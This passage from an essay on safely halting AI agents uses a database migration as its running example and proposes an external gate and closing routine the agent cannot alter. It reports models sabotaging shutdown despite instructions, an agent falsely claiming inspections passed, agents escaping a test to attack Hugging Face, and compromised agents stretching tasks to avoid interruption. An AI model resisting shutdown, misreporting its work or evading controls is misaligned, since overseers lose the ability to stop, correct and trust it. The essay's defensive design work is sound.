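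Tests of agents concentrate on whether the agent obeys. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios covering 16 kinds of risk, including failure to respond properly to an interruption. An agent fails if it keeps changing things after the interruption. It passes if it only looks at the situation, pauses, holds or cancels pending operations, saves its place, reports, or asks to resume. Across all the scenarios, the agents behaved unsafely 47.1% of the time on average, but interruption failures were among the less common kinds.

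*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) uses an even simpler criterion. An agent checking a server's disk space, memory and load is told to halt after its first or second command, and it counts as having stopped only if it issues no further commands. This is a fair standard for a task that only reads information, because stopping leaves nothing behind, but it would be a poor one for a task that has opened a port, because stopping at once could leave the port open.

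These requirements conflict only if the agent has to close the port itself. An agent that closes the port after an interruption fails the test Jia and colleagues used, and one that leaves it open does not leave the system in a safe state. But the test applies to the agent, while Article 14 applies to the whole system. If the agent stops and reports the open port, and something else closes it, the system can meet both requirements.

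Jia and colleagues also measured over-refusal, which they define as refusing or stopping when a safe way to advance the task was available. Agents with similarly low rates of unsafe behaviour differed substantially on this measure. But over-refusal, like a completion rate, does not measure how dangerous an agent's half-finished work is.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez sorts stops into four kinds:

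| Kind | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | An escalator's stop button | Bystanders may fail to press it, or press it needlessly |
| Sequenced | A chemical plant | An abrupt stop can release heat, pressure or toxic material |
| Networked | A railway | Stopping one train affects the others |
| Distributed | An AI agent | Several companies control the parts, and the agent may work around a halt |

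An escalator's emergency stop takes effect immediately and can injure riders, so engineers use a gradual stop for ordinary halts. Even when an American court halts a workplace operation that poses an imminent danger, the law allows the employer to wind it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

One task may need several kinds of stop. The migration needs a sequenced stop because the port should close before the shop reopens. It also needs a networked stop if other programs rely on the database, and a distributed stop if the model, the agent's program and the firewall run on different companies' machines.

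A stop order can also treat new and existing activity differently, much as half-barriers block the way onto a level crossing but not the way off. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, the US aviation regulator immediately grounded the type. Because an aircraft in flight cannot stop safely where it is, the regulator let those already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing", but did not let them fly the rest of the day's schedule.

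In a distributed system, it may be unclear whether the activity has stopped. Perez lists six places to halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Halting the model prevents new instructions, but other software may still carry out earlier ones. In the migration, the database server might keep copying after the model has stopped. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs, and it does not recall messages already sent.

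*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) addresses part of this problem. When a user changes an agent's instructions midway, the servers running the model usually abort the old requests and submit new ones, but output from the old run may still be waiting to take effect. The paper's system, RETIRE, gives each version of a run its own permission to publish output. It withdraws the old version's permission immediately and clears away its resources later, while the new version reuses any finished work that is still valid. Approach locking on the railway also separates withdrawing permission from releasing resources. In tests that replayed the timing of recorded interruptions to coding agents, no obsolete output got through. RETIRE controls what leaves the model's servers, so it cannot recall a command that a firewall has already carried out.

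An agent may also have delegated part of its task to other agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want authorised overseers to be able to stop agents safely, track any processes those agents have delegated, and resume the work safely if the stop was unwarranted. Without that tracking, an overseer could stop the migration agent and miss a second agent that is still copying records.

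### Weighing the cost of a halt

Somebody still has to decide whether to halt. Let C be the cost of halting now, L the loss if a compromised agent finishes, and p the probability that the agent is compromised, meaning that someone has misled it or that it is pursuing an aim of its own. Halting costs C either way, while letting the agent finish costs pL on average. Finishing is therefore better only when

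pL < C, or equivalently p < C ÷ L

Suppose the shop loses $1,000 for every hour it is closed and nobody can reopen it for ten hours, so C is $10,000. If a compromised agent would help a thief steal the customer database, L might be $1 million. The threshold is then 1%. If the probability that the agent is compromised is higher than that, the shop should halt it, even if the agent is almost certainly honest.

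The rule works only if halting prevents the loss. If a gate only refuses the agent's next call, the port stays open, perhaps to the thief. So "halting" here means disconnecting both servers until someone arrives.

The probability that the agent is compromised must account for any warning the gate has received. Suppose one migration in 1,000 involves a compromised agent, and the gate's alarm goes off in 90% of those migrations and 2% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 migrations, the alarm goes off in 90 compromised and 1,998 honest ones. Only about 4.3% of alarms are correct, but 4.3% of $1 million is $43,000, so halting is still cheaper than finishing. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 0.01%, and the agent should finish.

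C depends heavily on how soon help arrives. If an engineer on call could reopen the shop in half an hour, C would fall to $500 and the threshold to 0.05%. A shop with an engineer on call at night can therefore reasonably halt on much weaker suspicion. C is also close to zero before the first step, so even a small doubt is a good reason to wait at that point.

An orderly stop usually changes the answer more than a better estimate of p does. Suppose a prepared routine can stop the copying, close the port and reopen the shop on the old server, at a cost of $500 in lost orders and staff time. If the agent is compromised, reopening so soon might also expose customers to something it has tampered with, at an average cost of $20,000. The orderly stop then costs $500 + $20,000p:

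| Probability that the agent is compromised | Disconnect both servers | Orderly stop | Let the agent finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10,000 | $502 | $100 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $700 | $10,000 |
| 4.3% | $10,000 | $1,360 | $43,000 |
| 60% | $10,000 | $12,500 | $600,000 |

With these figures, the orderly stop is cheapest for any probability between about 0.05% and 47.5%. Below that range the agent should finish, and above it the shop should disconnect everything and investigate before it reopens. If the routine failed one time in ten, and each failure added the $10,000 cost of a full outage, the range would shrink to between about 0.15% and 42.5%.

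The calculation is less useful when the possible loss is very large. If L were $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.001%, and nobody can estimate the chance of compromise that precisely. For such tasks, a fixed rule to halt on any credible alarm is better than guesswork. The shop may also misjudge L, because much of the loss would fall on its customers.

Lawmakers have paid little attention to C, the cost of a stop. Perez found only two proposals that weigh it, and neither has become law. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, reflects a similar concern.

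### An agent that asks not to be interrupted

The strongest argument against protecting unfinished tasks is that a compromised agent could exploit the protection. It could open a port early and put off closing it, so that it always had an unfinished task. It could also describe stealing data as a closing step. If the gate let the agent judge whether an interruption was dangerous, a compromised agent would always say it was.

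Some models resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Moving the instruction into the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over what users type, made most of them resist more. These situations were artificial, and models often suspect that they are being tested. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, which is still far too often for a gate to rely on an agent's own opinion about whether it should stop.

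An honest agent can also be wrong about whether finishing is safe. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six models, using website tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions, or failed to reconcile what they had already changed with what the user now wanted. In one scenario from Jia and colleagues, an agent checking a building permit retrieved records showing that a fire-safety inspection was still outstanding. Under deadline pressure, it then stated that every inspection had passed and moved the permit to final closeout. An agent like that could sincerely report that finishing was safe.

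The cost rule is therefore for the shop and the people who design its gate. An agent should not use it to decide whether to obey a halt. Perez also cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of costs and benefits cannot express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command, because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. An agent that weighed the command against the cost of an outage would sometimes decide to carry on.

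Someone who knows nothing about a task may also have good reason to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew whose agents they were. It could not consult the agents' plan and had no reason to let them complete it.

### Closing steps that run without the agent

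A better approach is to have separate software, rather than the agent, carry out the closing steps. Before the task starts, people write and approve a short routine that can bring the system to a safe state from any point in the task. When the task is halted, the gate blocks every further call from the agent, and the separate software runs the routine. The agent gains nothing by asking for more time, because the routine ends the dangerous part of the task without the agent's help.

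The routine should take no instructions from the agent. It reads the state of the firewall, the servers and the shop directly, and then does one of three things:

| State when the halt arrives | What the routine does |
|---|---|
| The shop is still taking orders on the old server | Checks that the port is closed |
| The shop has stopped taking orders | Stops any copying, closes the port, connects the shop to the old server and reopens it |
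| The shop is taking orders on the new server | Checks that the port is closed and keeps the old copy |

In the second case, the routine goes back to the old server even if the copying has finished, because a compromised agent could have altered the copy. The old server still has every order until the shop reopens.

Perez likewise argues that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get round. Checking who gave the order has to rest on such controls too. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. If the gate had checked the stranger's identity, the agent's willingness to obey would have mattered much less.

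Process plants have used automatic shutdown systems of this kind for decades, and past failures show some of the systems' weaknesses. In 2017, investigators found malware called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. A closing routine is a similar target, so it needs its own login, which the agent cannot use, and the agent must not be able to edit the routine.

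A routine also does nothing until something starts it. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the control room received several high-pressure alarms, but staff blamed a familiar problem with the pipes. Four workers died in the chemical release that followed. For the migration, the gate could start the routine automatically if the port stays open past a deadline. Some researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for AI processors, which would stop working unless someone regularly renewed their permission to run. But if the deadline only cancelled the agent's permissions, the port would stay open, so the deadline must also trigger the closing steps.

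A fixed routine also covers only what its authors expected. If a compromised agent secretly opened a second port, a routine that closed only the first would report success. The routine should compare all the firewall's rules with a copy saved before the task began. This comparison would still miss a password that the agent had already sent to someone.

The agent might also try to trigger the routine. Perez mentions theoretical work by Thornley showing that some agents would have a reason to cause their own shutdown instead of preventing it. If reopening the old server would help an attacker, a compromised agent could behave suspiciously on purpose to trigger it. The routine's designers should consider what would happen if an enemy could start it at any moment. If serious harm would result, the routine needs a person's approval before it does more than close the port.

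Finally, a prepared stopping routine suits repetitive tasks with known side effects, such as a migration, but some tasks have no fixed ending to prepare for. An agent negotiating a contract or responding to a cyberattack may create obligations and risks that nobody could have listed beforehand. For such tasks, the realistic choices are to have a qualified person watch throughout, to limit what the agent can change, or to accept the full consequences of a sudden halt.

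### A gate for the migration

Before the shop stops taking orders, the agent submits all seven steps and the gate checks them together. Tallam argues more generally that a gate should decide whether a whole sequence is permissible before any part of it runs. If the shop's rules forbid deleting customer data, the gate should find the problem in step 7 during this check, when refusing would disrupt almost nothing.

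The gate also checks that every temporary risk in the plan has a step that ends it, and that the permissions will last long enough. Suppose the copying normally takes 40 minutes but once took 70. The gate could allow 90 minutes for copying and set no time limit on permission to close the port. Tallam recommends permissions that expire, which is sensible for access to the data, but permission to end a risk should last as long as the risk does.

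In Tallam's design, an action goes ahead only if every relevant control positively approves it. The gate can apply this rule to steps that create a risk, and let the approved closing steps go ahead unless a named person forbids them.

A plan cannot replace checks on individual calls, because the agent may depart from it. Each call has to match the plan, including the server address and port number. If the agent tries to copy the records somewhere else, the gate halts it and starts the closing routine.

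The plan sets the point of no return at the moment the shop reopens on the new server. Just before then, the gate makes its last full check, confirming that the port is closed, comparing the two copies and looking for any unresolved alarm.

The gate can also postpone the deletion in step 7. Perez proposes a legally required delay before certain irreversible actions take effect, to give someone time to intervene, except where the delay would itself be dangerous. The shop could keep the old copy for a week where the agent can't access it, then delete it. Closing the port would fall under the exception.

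The plan should name the people who can override the gate. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. The shop can give the power to stop work to more people, because with the routine in place a false alarm does little harm. Anyone on its staff could trigger an orderly stop after the gate has checked who they are. Only two named engineers, one of them on call during the migration, could let the agent continue after an alarm or cancel the routine. Before either engineer decides, the gate should display the reason for the alarm, to avoid a mistake like the one at Bad Aibling.

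Once everything has stopped, the gate records the state it has left behind. Suppose the halt came at 22:20, about halfway through the copying:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Halt | 22:20, by the engineer on call, after the agent tried to reach an unknown address |
| Port | Closed at 22:21, and a test connection failed as it should |
| Shop | Reopened on the old server at 22:23 |
| New server | Disconnected, with about half the customer records on it |
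| Still to do | Investigate the address, then delete the partial copy |
| Restart | Needs both named engineers |

This record has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. Tallam's design lets an investigator detect any later alteration to such records. The routine should also save the logs on both servers before it changes anything, because cleaning up can destroy evidence of what the agent did.

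Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Regulators specified repairs for the 737 MAX and required them on each aircraft before it flew again. Here, the engineers should first find out why the agent tried to reach the unknown address. If they decide to go ahead, the agent should submit a new plan instead of resuming its saved run, because customers have been placing orders on the old server since 22:23 and the half-finished copy is out of date.
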